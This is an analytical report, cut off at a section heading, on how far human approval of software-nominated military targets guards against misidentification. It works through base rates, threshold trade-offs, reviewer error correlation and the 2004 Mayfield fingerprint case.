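# Human approval of machine-selected targets: how far it guards against misidentification, and how many false positives it justifies

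## Machine nominations, human approval and the ways each can err

In human approval of machine-selected targets, software searches sensor data for things an armed force may want to attack, and a person decides whether each attack goes ahead. Each time the software identifies an object or person as a target, it makes a nomination, which the human reviewer approves or rejects. Supporters often argue that, because the reviewer can refuse, the software may make more false nominations than anyone would accept from a weapon that fires without human approval. Part of that argument is simple arithmetic, but the rest depends on how often reviewers approve the software's mistakes.

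Automated targeting predates the current interest in AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for, tracks and fires on airborne threats without operator input during the engagement. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) points out that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places, where the risk of misidentification is much greater.

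### From sensor to weapon

Suppose a drone's thermal camera films a pickup truck beside a line of trees at night. The processing chain that *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) laid out for the US Army still describes what happens next. Software removes noise and steadies the picture. It then marks regions that stand out, perhaps because they are moving or did not appear in an earlier image of the same place. This step, called detection, marks the truck only as a patch that may deserve a closer look.

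The software extracts features such as shape and spectrum from the patch and compares them with templates or stored models of targets. How finely it has to sort the object depends on the mission. Ratches distinguished classification (tracked or wheeled), recognition (truck or tank) and identification (one model of tank or another). His finest level was "fingerprinting", which means establishing that a vehicle is the exact one from which somebody planted a bomb.

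The comparison produces a score for how closely the object resembles a target. The software nominates any object that scores above a threshold someone set beforehand. If the truck scores 0.72 and the threshold is 0.70, a box appears around the truck on the reviewer's screen. If the threshold is 0.75, no box appears, and the reviewer never learns that the software came close to nominating the truck. If the box appears and the reviewer answers "go", a weapon attacks the truck (the engagement).

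The nomination can be wrong in two ways. The software may mistake a tractor with a similar heat pattern for a military truck, or it may recognise the type of truck correctly when this particular one belongs to a farmer. Ratches saw the second problem growing. He wrote that detecting a human being had once been enough, but soldiers now also had to determine whether that person was hostile, which he ranked among the hardest tasks. Both errors count here as false positives, or false nominations, because neither nominated object is a legitimate target.

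### The four outcomes and the base rate

Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are legitimate targets. The base rate, the share of legitimate targets among everything examined, is then 1 percent. Suppose also that the software nominates 90 of the 100 targets and 2 percent of the other vehicles. These figures are invented, but any system produces the same four outcomes: targets it nominates, targets it misses, non-targets it nominates and non-targets it passes over.

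| | Legitimate target | Not a legitimate target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software nominates | 90 correct nominations | 198 false positives | 288 |
| Software does not nominate | 10 misses | 9,702 correct rejections | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the software nominates, which here is 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Although this rate is low, 69 percent of the nominations the reviewer sees are wrong (198 out of 288), because the reviewer doesn't see the 9,702 non-targets that the software passed over. Non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even 2 percent of them is more than the 90 targets that the software correctly nominated.

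In symbols, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of real targets that the software nominates, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

share of nominations that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*]

With *d* fixed at 90 percent and *f* at 2 percent, the share of nominations that are wrong depends on how common targets are where the software operates. If one vehicle in ten is a target, 17 percent of nominations are wrong, and if one in a thousand is, 96 percent are. For half the nominations to be right, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.9 percent where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, and to about 0.09 percent where one in a thousand is.

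The software's specification is therefore not enough to judge the quality of a list of nominations, because the base rate depends on where people point the sensor and what they tell the software to examine. Few of the fast objects that a naval gun tracks closing on a warship are harmless, while almost everything a drone observes over a town is. Quoted error figures can also be ambiguous, since "2 percent false positives" could mean 2 percent of the non-targets or 2 percent of the nominations. In the example above, false positives would make up 69 percent of the nominations.

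### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the software miss more real targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Engineers measure this trade-off by running the software on test images in which the position of every real target is known. They rank the detections from most to least confident, then work down the list, plotting the running total of real targets found against the running total of false positives. The resulting line is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reducing false positives without missing more targets requires software with a better curve.

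According to Ratches, the developers of most algorithms that laboratories had tested by 2011 first decided how many false alarms the mission could tolerate, then set the threshold from that number and the detection probability they wanted. He also warned that each curve of detection probability against false alarms holds only for the software, scene, training images and test images that produced it. If the background or the condition of the target changes, the same threshold may give a different false alarm rate.

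Ratches used a different unit from the table above, counting false alarms per square degree of view for ground sensors and per square kilometre for airborne ones. At half a false alarm per square kilometre, a search of 400 square kilometres produces 200 false nominations. That is a false-positive rate of 2 percent if the area contains 10,000 vehicles that are not targets, but 20 percent if it contains 1,000. A count per area is therefore useful for estimating the reviewer's workload, but it is a poor measure of how well the software tells targets from other things.

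Suppose the threshold in the example were lowered, so that the software nominated 97 of the 100 targets and 5 percent of the non-targets. It would find seven more targets, but false positives would rise from 198 to 495, or about 42 more for each additional target. No commander could defend that setting in a weapon that fired on every nomination. It begins to look acceptable when a person reviews the nominations first, which is why the argument for a lower threshold is appealing.

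The reviewer can also make two kinds of error. One is to approve a false nomination, and the share of false nominations approved is the false-approval rate. The other is to refuse a correct nomination, which lowers the true-approval rate, the share of correct nominations approved. Review can remove some of the 198 false positives, but it cannot recover the 10 targets that the software never nominated, and every correct nomination that the reviewer refuses becomes a further miss. A mistaken engagement, meaning an attack on something that is not a legitimate target, therefore requires both a false nomination and a reviewer who approves it.

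### Approval, veto and no review

Engineers long ago gave separate names to target recognition systems with and without a human decision-maker. In aided target recognition, as Ratches described it, the software annotates an image and a human observer makes the final decision. Automatic target recognition has no such observer. His example was the last phase of a missile's flight, when the seeker in its nose finds the target. Ratches expected aided recognition to mature sooner because it could leave the harder judgements to the human. On that reasoning, imperfect software is usable when a person makes the final decision.

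US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The governing text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The software may find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, so long as the operator keeps control over which targets the weapon engages. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has therefore not selected a target in this sense.

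An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department includes operator-supervised weapons in this class, although they let a person stop an engagement, so a human veto does not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Class under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve before release | No attack | Semi-autonomous weapon |
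| A person may veto | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous weapon, operator-supervised |
| No person reviews | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous weapon |
| Software only recommends; people decide and act | No attack | None, unless the software is part of a weapon system |

People often call both approval and veto human control, but the middle column shows why they deserve separate treatment. A reviewer who is distracted, short of time or out of radio contact blocks an attack if it needs approval, but lets it through if it goes ahead unless vetoed. A false nomination that nobody vetoes in time therefore has the same effect as one that somebody approved.

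Some weapons are hard to classify under these definitions. A lock-on-after-launch missile searches for its target only in flight, and Ratches used such seekers as an example of fully automatic recognition. The Department of Defense can class the same missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A person has then approved a target, but nobody reviews the seeker's own recognition of it. The drones in Ukraine raise a similar problem. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many of them carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. The weapon fits the semi-autonomous definition if the software only homes in on the vehicle that the pilot chose, but if it can lose that vehicle and lock on to another,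 nobody reviews the new choice.

A weapon's class depends on whether an operator holds the decision, not on how well anyone reviews the nominations. An operator who approves every nomination after a glance still holds the decision. The directive separately requires that weapons of both classes allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions, but do not release weapons themselves. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. They place autonomous weapons in the phase of the targeting cycle in which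 forces carry out a mission, and decision support in both that phase and earlier ones, when staff develop lists of targets. They add that the distinction between the two can be unclear in use.

An error can enter well before anyone approves a target. Sari describes target selection in military doctrine as a staged process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates by applying successive sets of criteria. An autonomous weapon typically performs only the last stage, matching sensor data against a profile that people wrote earlier. He therefore argues that selection is never wholly automated, even in a weapon that fires by itself. By the same reasoning, a person who approves the last step may be relying on earlier steps that software performed.

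Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it excludes much decision-support software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close that gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a rewrite, though he too sees a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

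The American definitions are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which summarised Washington Post reporting, described the revision as still in progress after that month's UN talks in Geneva. This report uses the 2023 wording.

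Human control may be moving from approving targets towards vetoing them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a revised US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and discusses a future shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

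The case for allowing a machine more false positives is strongest where a person must approve each nomination before weapon release, because a false positive then harms nobody unless the reviewer approves it. How much more often can the machine acceptably be wrong if a person can refuse its nominations?

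## Why a human check could justify more false positives

If a weapon fires on every nomination, every false positive becomes a mistaken engagement. If a reviewer refuses nine in ten false nominations, only one in ten does, so the software could make ten times as many false nominations without increasing the number of wrong objects attacked. This is the simplest argument for tolerating more false positives. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on several other assumptions.

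### Six premises

In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. Mistaken engagements matter, and false nominations matter only if they lead to them.
2. The reviewer refuses a known share of false nominations.
3. Somebody measured that share on the software's own errors.
4. The share stays the same when the number of nominations rises.
5. Missed targets are costly, so it is worth finding more of them.
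6. A false nomination that the reviewer refuses does little harm.

Lawyers may dispute the first premise, since more than final outcomes may matter in law. The next three premises concern the false-approval rate, *h*. The true-approval rate is *t*.

An error rate for non-targets in general can easily be mistaken for *h*. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which people labelled objects hostile or non-hostile with the help of a decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree correctly would recognise 87 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6 percent of the non-hostile objects hostile. But a reviewer of machine nominations sees only the non-targets that the software has already misidentified, and people may misidentify these more often too.

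Engineers have usually made this argument in parts. US Army laboratories evaluated more than 75 target recognition systems from the early 1980s on, and the early ones never detected more than 70 percent of targets, even in simple scenes. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*, called acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal". The Army's less ambitious aim was aided recognition, in which a person confirms each object.

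Dougherty (2005) reached a similar position in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a report for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. The board found false alarm rates too high for autonomous weapons, and advised the Air Force to consider how the consequences of error differ between stages of an attack. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) likewise argues that if a failure causes a weapon to engage the wrong target, the consequences could be far greater with an autonomous weapon than with an equivalent one that has a person in the loop.

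Such comparisons favour having a reviewer, but how many more false positives the reviewer justifies is a further question, and it needs numbers.

### Safety or more targets

Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are targets and the software can use either of two thresholds. With the strict threshold, it nominates 80 targets and about 10 non-targets. With the loose one, it nominates 95 targets and 99 non-targets. Suppose also that the reviewer approves 10 percent of false nominations (*h* = 0.1) and 95 percent of correct ones (*t* = 0.95).

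| Threshold | Review | Correct engagements | Mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | 80 | 10 |
| Strict | Yes | 76 | 1 |
| Loose | No | 95 | 99 |
| Loose | Yes | 90 | 10 |

The argument for loosening rests on a comparison between the loose setting with human review and the strict setting without it. The software makes ten times as many false nominations at the loose setting, but both systems produce about 10 mistaken engagements, and the reviewed system hits 90 targets instead of 80.

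However, a force with a reviewer could also keep the strict threshold, hitting 76 targets and attacking one wrong object. With the same reviewer, the loose threshold hits 14 more targets and attacks 9 more wrong objects. The same refusals can't both reduce mistakes and offset the mistakes that a looser threshold adds. An official who loosens the threshold this far because a person checks the results cannot then say that the check makes the system safer than the strict weapon firing without review, since both attack 10 wrong objects.

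Settings between the two would give some of each benefit, and the arithmetic does not show which mixture to prefer. Dougherty's board chose safety for software that reads radar images. In tests at a setting that found 90 percent of targets, the software labelled half the non-targets it was shown as targets, and it made the same mistake with 90 percent of the non-target vehicles of about the right size. At a setting that found only half the targets, it mislabelled 10 percent of all non-targets. The board recommended lower detection rates together with human involvement, so it did not treat the human as a reason to detect more.

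It did accept a high-detection setting at one stage, when a weapon searches for a target that people have already chosen, because the search area is by then so small that false alarms are unlikely. That reasoning relies on a favourable base rate in a small area, so it would hold even if nobody could refuse the weapon's choice.

### How far the threshold can fall

The general rule is to set the threshold for calling something a target where the expected value is highest. It comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy signal contains something real. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to people who authorise or abort engagements, assigning a value to each of the four outcomes (target or non-target, classified rightly or wrongly).

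We need only two differences between those values. Let *B* be the value of attacking a target rather than missing it, which includes preventing any harm the target would otherwise do. Let *C* be the loss from attacking a non-target rather than leaving it alone, which includes the harm to any victims. *C* is above zero even in an empty desert because, as Ratches noted, firing at a false target can reveal the shooter's position and draw return fire.

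Before the software examines an object, the odds that it is a target are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. The object's score changes those odds. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is for a target than for a non-target. Multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the weapon fires on every nomination, a nomination is worthwhile when the new odds multiplied by *B* exceed *C*. Rearranged, that means:

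likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*C*/*B*)

With a reviewer, a nominated target leads to an attack only with probability *t*, and a nominated non-target only with probability *h*. The expected benefit therefore shrinks from *B* to *tB* and the expected cost from *C* to *hC*:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*C*/*B*) × (*h*/*t*)

Adding a reviewer multiplies the required likelihood ratio by *h*/*t*. With *h* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.95, that factor is 0.105, so the required ratio falls to about a tenth of what it would be without review.

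Applied to the example, the rule is less permissive than the simple multiplication. The loose setting adds 15 of the 100 targets and about 89 of the 9,900 non-targets, so the added objects have an average likelihood ratio of about 17. Suppose first that a mistaken engagement is exactly as bad as a correct one is good (*C* = *B*). The ratio must then exceed 99 without review but only 10.4 with it, so in this case the reviewer justifies the loose setting.

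Now suppose a mistaken engagement is ten times as bad as a correct one is good. The bars rise to 990 and 104, and the added objects clear neither, even though the reviewer is as good as before. The two reviewed settings break even when a mistaken engagement is 1.6 times as bad as a correct one is good. Anyone who thinks killing a farmer in his truck is at least twice as bad as destroying a military truck is good should therefore keep the strict threshold, even with a reviewer who refuses nine in ten false nominations.

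The same rule shows why a count of refusals is poor evidence of a useful check. A reviewer who refuses 90 percent of all nominations, right or wrong, has *h* = *t* = 0.1. At the loose setting, this person would stop 89 mistaken engagements but also 85 or 86 correct ones. The remaining attacks would contain the same proportion of mistakes as the software's nominations. Since *h*/*t* = 1, the review leaves the bar unchanged and justifies no loosening.

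*Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Park, 2011) includes such a reviewer as a limiting case in a model of drones that patrol a perimeter and investigate alarms. Real threats are rare in the model, and the operator is a fallible sensor whose chance of reporting correctly depends on how long the drone stays over the alarm. An operator who cannot tell threats from nuisances is right half the time about each, so *h* and *t* are both 0.5. Longer viewing can improve both rates, so neither is fixed for a given operator.

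Lowering the threshold changes the decision only for objects that the strict setting would have passed over, so *h* should be measured using the reviewer's error rates on those objects. An average over the whole list could be misleading in either direction, because objects with lower scores may look less like targets and be easier to refuse, or they may be blurred and half hidden and so harder to judge.

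### What each review costs

So far the reviewer's time has been free. If each review costs *k*, whatever the reviewer decides, the rule becomes:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*hC* + *k*)/(*tB* − *k*)

The burden of review raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, so the threshold has to be stricter. In the example with *C* = *B*, the loose setting gains about 14.3 targets and adds 8.9 mistaken engagements, for a net gain worth 5.3 correct engagements, but the reviewer has to examine 104 more nominations. The loose setting is therefore worthwhile only if the burden of each review is less than about a twentieth of the value of a correct engagement.

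In the hostile-or-not experiment described above, a classification took 9 to 15 seconds. At that pace, a single reviewer would need 14 to 23 minutes for the strict setting's 90 nominations and 29 to 49 minutes for the loose setting's 194. Whether the extra time matters depends on what else the reviewer has to do and how long the targets stay in place.

Dougherty's study contains a starker calculation. It divides a search into finding and confirming, and assumes that confirmation is perfect: it rejects every false detection and accepts every real target. In the terms used here, *h* = 0 and *t* = 1. With free reviews, the bar would then fall to zero and the software could nominate everything. Only the time spent confirming limits how loose it should be. For one aircraft that must stop searching while it confirms, the study gives:

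effective search rate = *a*/(1 + *anT*)

Here *a* is the area the aircraft can search in an hour, *n* the number of false detections per square kilometre, and *T* the hours needed to confirm each. The study used an illustrative search rate of 4,000 square kilometres an hour and confirmation times from one to five minutes. It also reported tests on detailed radar images, in which one setting found 90 percent of targets with about one false alarm per square kilometre and another found 50 percent with 0.02.

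With those settings and one minute per confirmation, the formula shows that the aircraft covers only 59 square kilometres an hour at the loose setting, because each hour of searching creates almost 67 hours of confirming. At the strict setting it covers about 1,700. If targets are evenly spread and there is plenty of ground left to search, the aircraft finds about 16 times as many targets per hour at the strict setting, although it misses half of those it passes. A second aircraft could help by doing the confirming, but if it had to fly over each false detection to see it, it would need to fly at 4,000 kilometres an hour at the loose setting.

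Reviewers were scarce in 2005, as the calculation assumes, although a force could hire more. The false alarm rate on coarser radar images was up to a hundred times too high for wide-area screening of the images one Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, could collect. Dougherty expected recognition software to make analysts more productive without reducing their workload.

*Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) studies drones that look for small landmines by the spectrum of light they reflect. It notes that a detector can have a strong ROC curve overall and still rank some false positives above real mines. It therefore recommends counting how many candidates an operator must review before reaching each mine. In the paper's method, a person confirms detections, but the experiment used the known positions of the mines to simulate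 that person.

### Setting the threshold for machine and person together

Sorkin and Woods showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) that an alarm with a human monitor needs a different threshold from one that acts alone. They were writing about factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a person who examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors monitoring noisy, partly correlated channels.

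Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to optimize the alarm's own detection and false alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this does not optimize the combined performance of the alarm and its operator. The combined performance was highly sensitive to how the threshold interacted with the operator's monitoring strategy, and they concluded that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

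This supports part of the case for loosening, since the right threshold for a weapon that fires alone is probably wrong for one with a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the threshold should always be lower with a reviewer. The *h*/*t* rule treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, whereas in Sorkin and Woods's model the person's strategy matters, and a person may respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring them. A more sensitive detector can then make the whole system less safe, as when people ignore a smoke alarm that goes off too often.

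In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) gave 47 people passages to correct with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted some correct words and missed some errors. The better threshold for highlighting words depended on both the user's ability and the passage's difficulty. On the easier passages, a more sensitive checker reduced the errors of higher-ability users by 30 percent. Targeting is a very different task, and the researchers expected the right adjustments to differ between applications. Still, a single permitted false-positive rate for all reviewers and conditions looks hard to defend.

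Reviewers could be allowed to choose their own threshold, but people are not reliably good at this. Participants in the spell-checking experiment were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that served them better. In an earlier experiment that Gadala and colleagues cite, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan attribute part of this difficulty to how strongly users react to false positives. A reviewer who has just handled several false positives may set the threshold too high, given how many targets are being missed.

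### What a missed target costs

Designers typically set alarm thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007). In some work, such as search and rescue, that is plainly right. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that sends several drones to look for people after a disaster such as an earthquake, and a human operator must approve each suspected find. The operator can set separate thresholds for low-confidence and high-confidence finds to balance false alarms against misses. A low threshold makes sense here because a missed survivor may die, while wrongly approving a heap of rubble wastes a trip.

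Weapons reverse half of that comparison, because a wrong approval can also kill someone. The other half, the harm from missing a real target, varies greatly. If a ship's defences miss an incoming missile, the crew may die within a minute. In the *h*/*t* rule, that makes *B* very large and the threshold very low. The threshold would be low even without a reviewer, so the case for a loose one in air defence comes mainly from the danger of the missile. Review may even weaken that case, because approvals that arrive too late have the same effect as refusals, so they lower *t* and raise *h*/*t*.

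Missing a supply truck parked far behind the front may do little harm if the force can find it the next day or with another sensor. If the force already has more approved targets than missiles, one more adds almost nothing. *B* is then small and *C*/*B* is large, so even a tenfold reduction can leave the threshold too high for weak evidence to meet.

A strict threshold, however, tends to miss the targets that are harder to detect. Dougherty described the targets found at the lower detection rate as the easier ones, so the rest presumably include vehicles that are camouflaged or partly hidden. An enemy will often try hardest to hide what matters most. The 14 extra targets in the example could therefore be worth more than average, and an estimate of *B* should use their value instead of the average for all targets.

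Autonomous weapons may also be easiest to justify where the targets are most distinctive. War on the Rocks argues that it is easier to imagine demonstrating the effectiveness of weapons that target ships or planes than of weapons trained to attack individual people. For individuals, *h* would have to be much higher, since the software would probably nominate more people by mistake and a person wrongly approved may be a civilian.

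### What happens after a refusal

Rejected nominations hurt nobody directly, but they take up the reviewer's time and can discourage use of the system. Ratches reported that false alarms on the ground can become so frequent that operators switch the aid off, which loses its correct nominations too. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, a study in which people rated simulated recognition systems with different detection and false alarm levels, likewise suggests that users see little tactical value in a system that performs below a certain level. The threshold can therefore be too loose even if the reviewer never approves a mistake.

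A more serious problem is that the refused object usually stays where it is. If the farmer's truck is still beside the trees when the drone next passes, the software may nominate it again. With *h* = 0.1, the chance that a reviewer refuses it in all of five independent reviews is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance of at least one approval, which is enough to destroy the truck. For *n* such reviews, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which reaches 65 percent after ten.

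If the software nominated each of the 99 non-targets in the loose example five times, the force would attack about 40 of them instead of 10. It would also attack nearly all the nominated targets, because a target refused once would probably be approved later. The effective value of *h*/*t* would rise from 0.105 to 0.41, so the review would justify a bar only about two and a half times lower, instead of about ten times lower.

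Five independent reviews are close to a worst case. A reviewer who sees the same image each time may give the same answer, and repetition then adds no risk beyond the original 10 percent. Real cases will probably fall between these extremes, because a new shift, a different camera angle or worse light can each change the judgement.

The software's output can change too. Ratches and colleagues described a measure called consistency, which is how often an algorithm gives the same answer for successive frames of the same scene when only noise has changed. A non-target that scores close to the threshold may fall short in many frames and then cross it in one. A sensor that watches a road all day therefore gives each vehicle many chances to be nominated. A false-positive rate measured on single images can understate how many different vehicles eventually reach the reviewer, and *h* measured on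 single reviews can understate how many of them somebody approves.

Keeping a record of refusals would help. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* recommends that practical systems track the locations an operator has already reviewed. That is simpler for a landmine than for a truck, which moves. Blocking every refused object would also permanently exclude the real targets the reviewer wrongly refused, about 5 of the 95 correctly nominated targets in the loose example. A force could instead let the software renominate a refused object only when new evidence appears. Someone would then have to decide what counts as new evidence, and another frame of the same truck from the same angle should not count.

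## What makes a review independent

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that reviewers approve 10 percent of false nominations. Reviewers' measured error rate on non-targets in general can replace that figure only if the review is independent, meaning reviewers are no more likely to err on the non-targets the software got wrong than on other non-targets.

### How a small correlation spoils the check

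Independence has to be tested on non-targets alone, because a good reviewer and good software will agree about most objects when both are usually right. Independence is also different from skill. A reviewer who decides each nomination by tossing a coin is independent of the software but approves about half of its mistakes.

Let *a* now be the software's false-positive rate, and *b* the share of non-targets that the reviewer, working unaided, would wrongly call targets. If the errors are independent, both err on a share *ab* of the non-targets. With a correlation of *r* between the errors, the share becomes:

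P(both err) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two errors, each treated as a yes-or-no event. Dividing by *a* gives the false-approval rate:

*h* = *b* + *r*√((1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)/*a*)

At the loose setting in the earlier example, *a* is 1 percent. Suppose *b* is 10 percent.

| Correlation of errors (*r*) | False-approval rate (*h*) | Mistaken engagements from 99 false nominations |
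|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 1% | 1 |
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 39 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 69 |
| 0.3 | nearly 100% | 99 |

A correlation of 0.2, which would count as weak in most research, raises *h* so much here because one error rate is ten times the other. Errors with such unequal rates cannot have a correlation much above 0.3, and at that maximum the reviewer approves every false nomination. A given correlation also raises *h* more when the software errs less often. If the software wrongly nominated only one non-target in a thousand, a correlation of 0.05 would raise *h* to 57 percent, although there would be far fewer false nominations to approve.

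Even a value of 0.05 is enough to defeat the case for the loose setting. With *h* at 25 percent and the true-approval rate still at 95 percent, the likelihood ratio that a nomination must exceed rises from 10.4 to 26, even if the harm of a mistaken engagement only equals the benefit of a correct one. The objects that the loose setting adds have an average ratio of about 17, which is below the required 26.

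The reviewer in the top row of the table is better than independent, because this person's errors fall mostly on objects that the software classifies correctly. A force that knows its software confuses tractors with trucks could look for reviewers who are good at recognising tractors.

### The same evidence twice

Suppose a drone's camera is slightly out of focus and a tractor looks like a military truck. A second analyst who studies the same frame may catch the first analyst's careless errors but can't recover detail that the camera never recorded, so both can make the same mistake even if they work in separate rooms.

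A shared database can cause the same problem. Suppose a register wrongly lists the farmer's truck as an enemy unit's, and the software raised the truck's score because of that entry. A reviewer who consults the register will seem to find confirmation, but the software has already counted that evidence. If 40 percent of false nominations came from such entries, and the reviewer approved all of those and 10 percent of the rest, *h* would be 46 percent. Reading the register more carefully would not lower *h*. Shared databases that gave the wrong location for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade misled reviewers before NATO bombed it in 1999.

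Fingerprint research shows how often people make the same mistake when they judge the same evidence without conferring. Examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged mark left by a finger on an object, with a clear print from a known person. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) analysed decisions by 72 examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8 percent of the true matches they compared. When one examiner made this mistake, a second examiner made it on the same prints an estimated 19 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

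The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.11 for those figures. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a later experiment with 156 examiners, found that they wrongly ruled out 4.2 percent of true matches and that other examiners repeated 15 percent of those errors. If both examiners err equally often, that again implies a correlation of about 0.11. In the targeting example, this correlation would make *h* 43 percent. The comparison is loose, since these errors were misses by two people rather than false positives by a person and a machine, but it shows how much correlation can remain when examiners don't know each other's answers.

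Ulery and colleagues recorded six false matches, each on a different pair of prints, and no other examiner repeated one in about 140 decisions on the same pairs. In the 2025 experiment, examiners made false matches on 0.2 percent of non-matching pairs, again with no repeats, and one participant made most of them. These errors look like individual slips, which a second person is well placed to catch. The examiners were also very cautious. In the 2025 experiment they identified only 63 percent of true matches, and for most of the rest they gave no conclusion or judged the print unusable. A targeting reviewer who was that cautious would refuse many real targets.

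### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings, to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI held Mayfield for 14 days before it withdrew the match.

The procedure was much like human approval of machine-selected targets. Software searched the prints of more than 47 million people and returned the closest candidates. One examiner judged Mayfield's print a match, a second verified it, and the unit chief agreed. A court-appointed expert later did too, so four experienced people approved the same false match.

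The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, blamed much of the error on an unusual resemblance. As many as ten features of the print from the bag were consistent with both men's fingers. A search of a huge database finds the right person if that person is in it, but it also finds the wrong people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. One veteran examiner recalled 25 to 30 mistaken identifications from 14 years on a certification board, all but one of which began with a computer search. His count does not include correct identifications that began the same way. The 2025 experiment, which used pairs from a newer and larger FBI search system, found no sign that false matches had increased.

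The examiner had also reasoned backwards, reading features of Mayfield's print into the blurred parts of the mark. Five of the 15 points of agreement he charted corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger, and there was no evidence that he had noted any of the five before he saw Mayfield's print. This is the best reason for asking reviewers to form a judgment before they see the machine's answer, since the answer may change what they see in the evidence.

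Outside experts consulted by the FBI thought that knowing the first verdict had biased the later examinations, but the Inspector General found too little evidence for that. The verifier was a retired examiner who did not depend on the first one for work or promotion, and he waited for the original inked prints before deciding. The court's expert had no reason to please the FBI.

But the court's expert knew the FBI's conclusion, and he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error is good evidence that freedom from institutional pressure is not enough, but an examiner who was unaware of the match might not have made it.

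Pressure may still have mattered in the laboratory's other work. The unit chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may not really have been checking it. Even an independent refusal is of little use if it does not stop the process. The Spanish police reported on 13 April that the comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May.

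### What blinding changed

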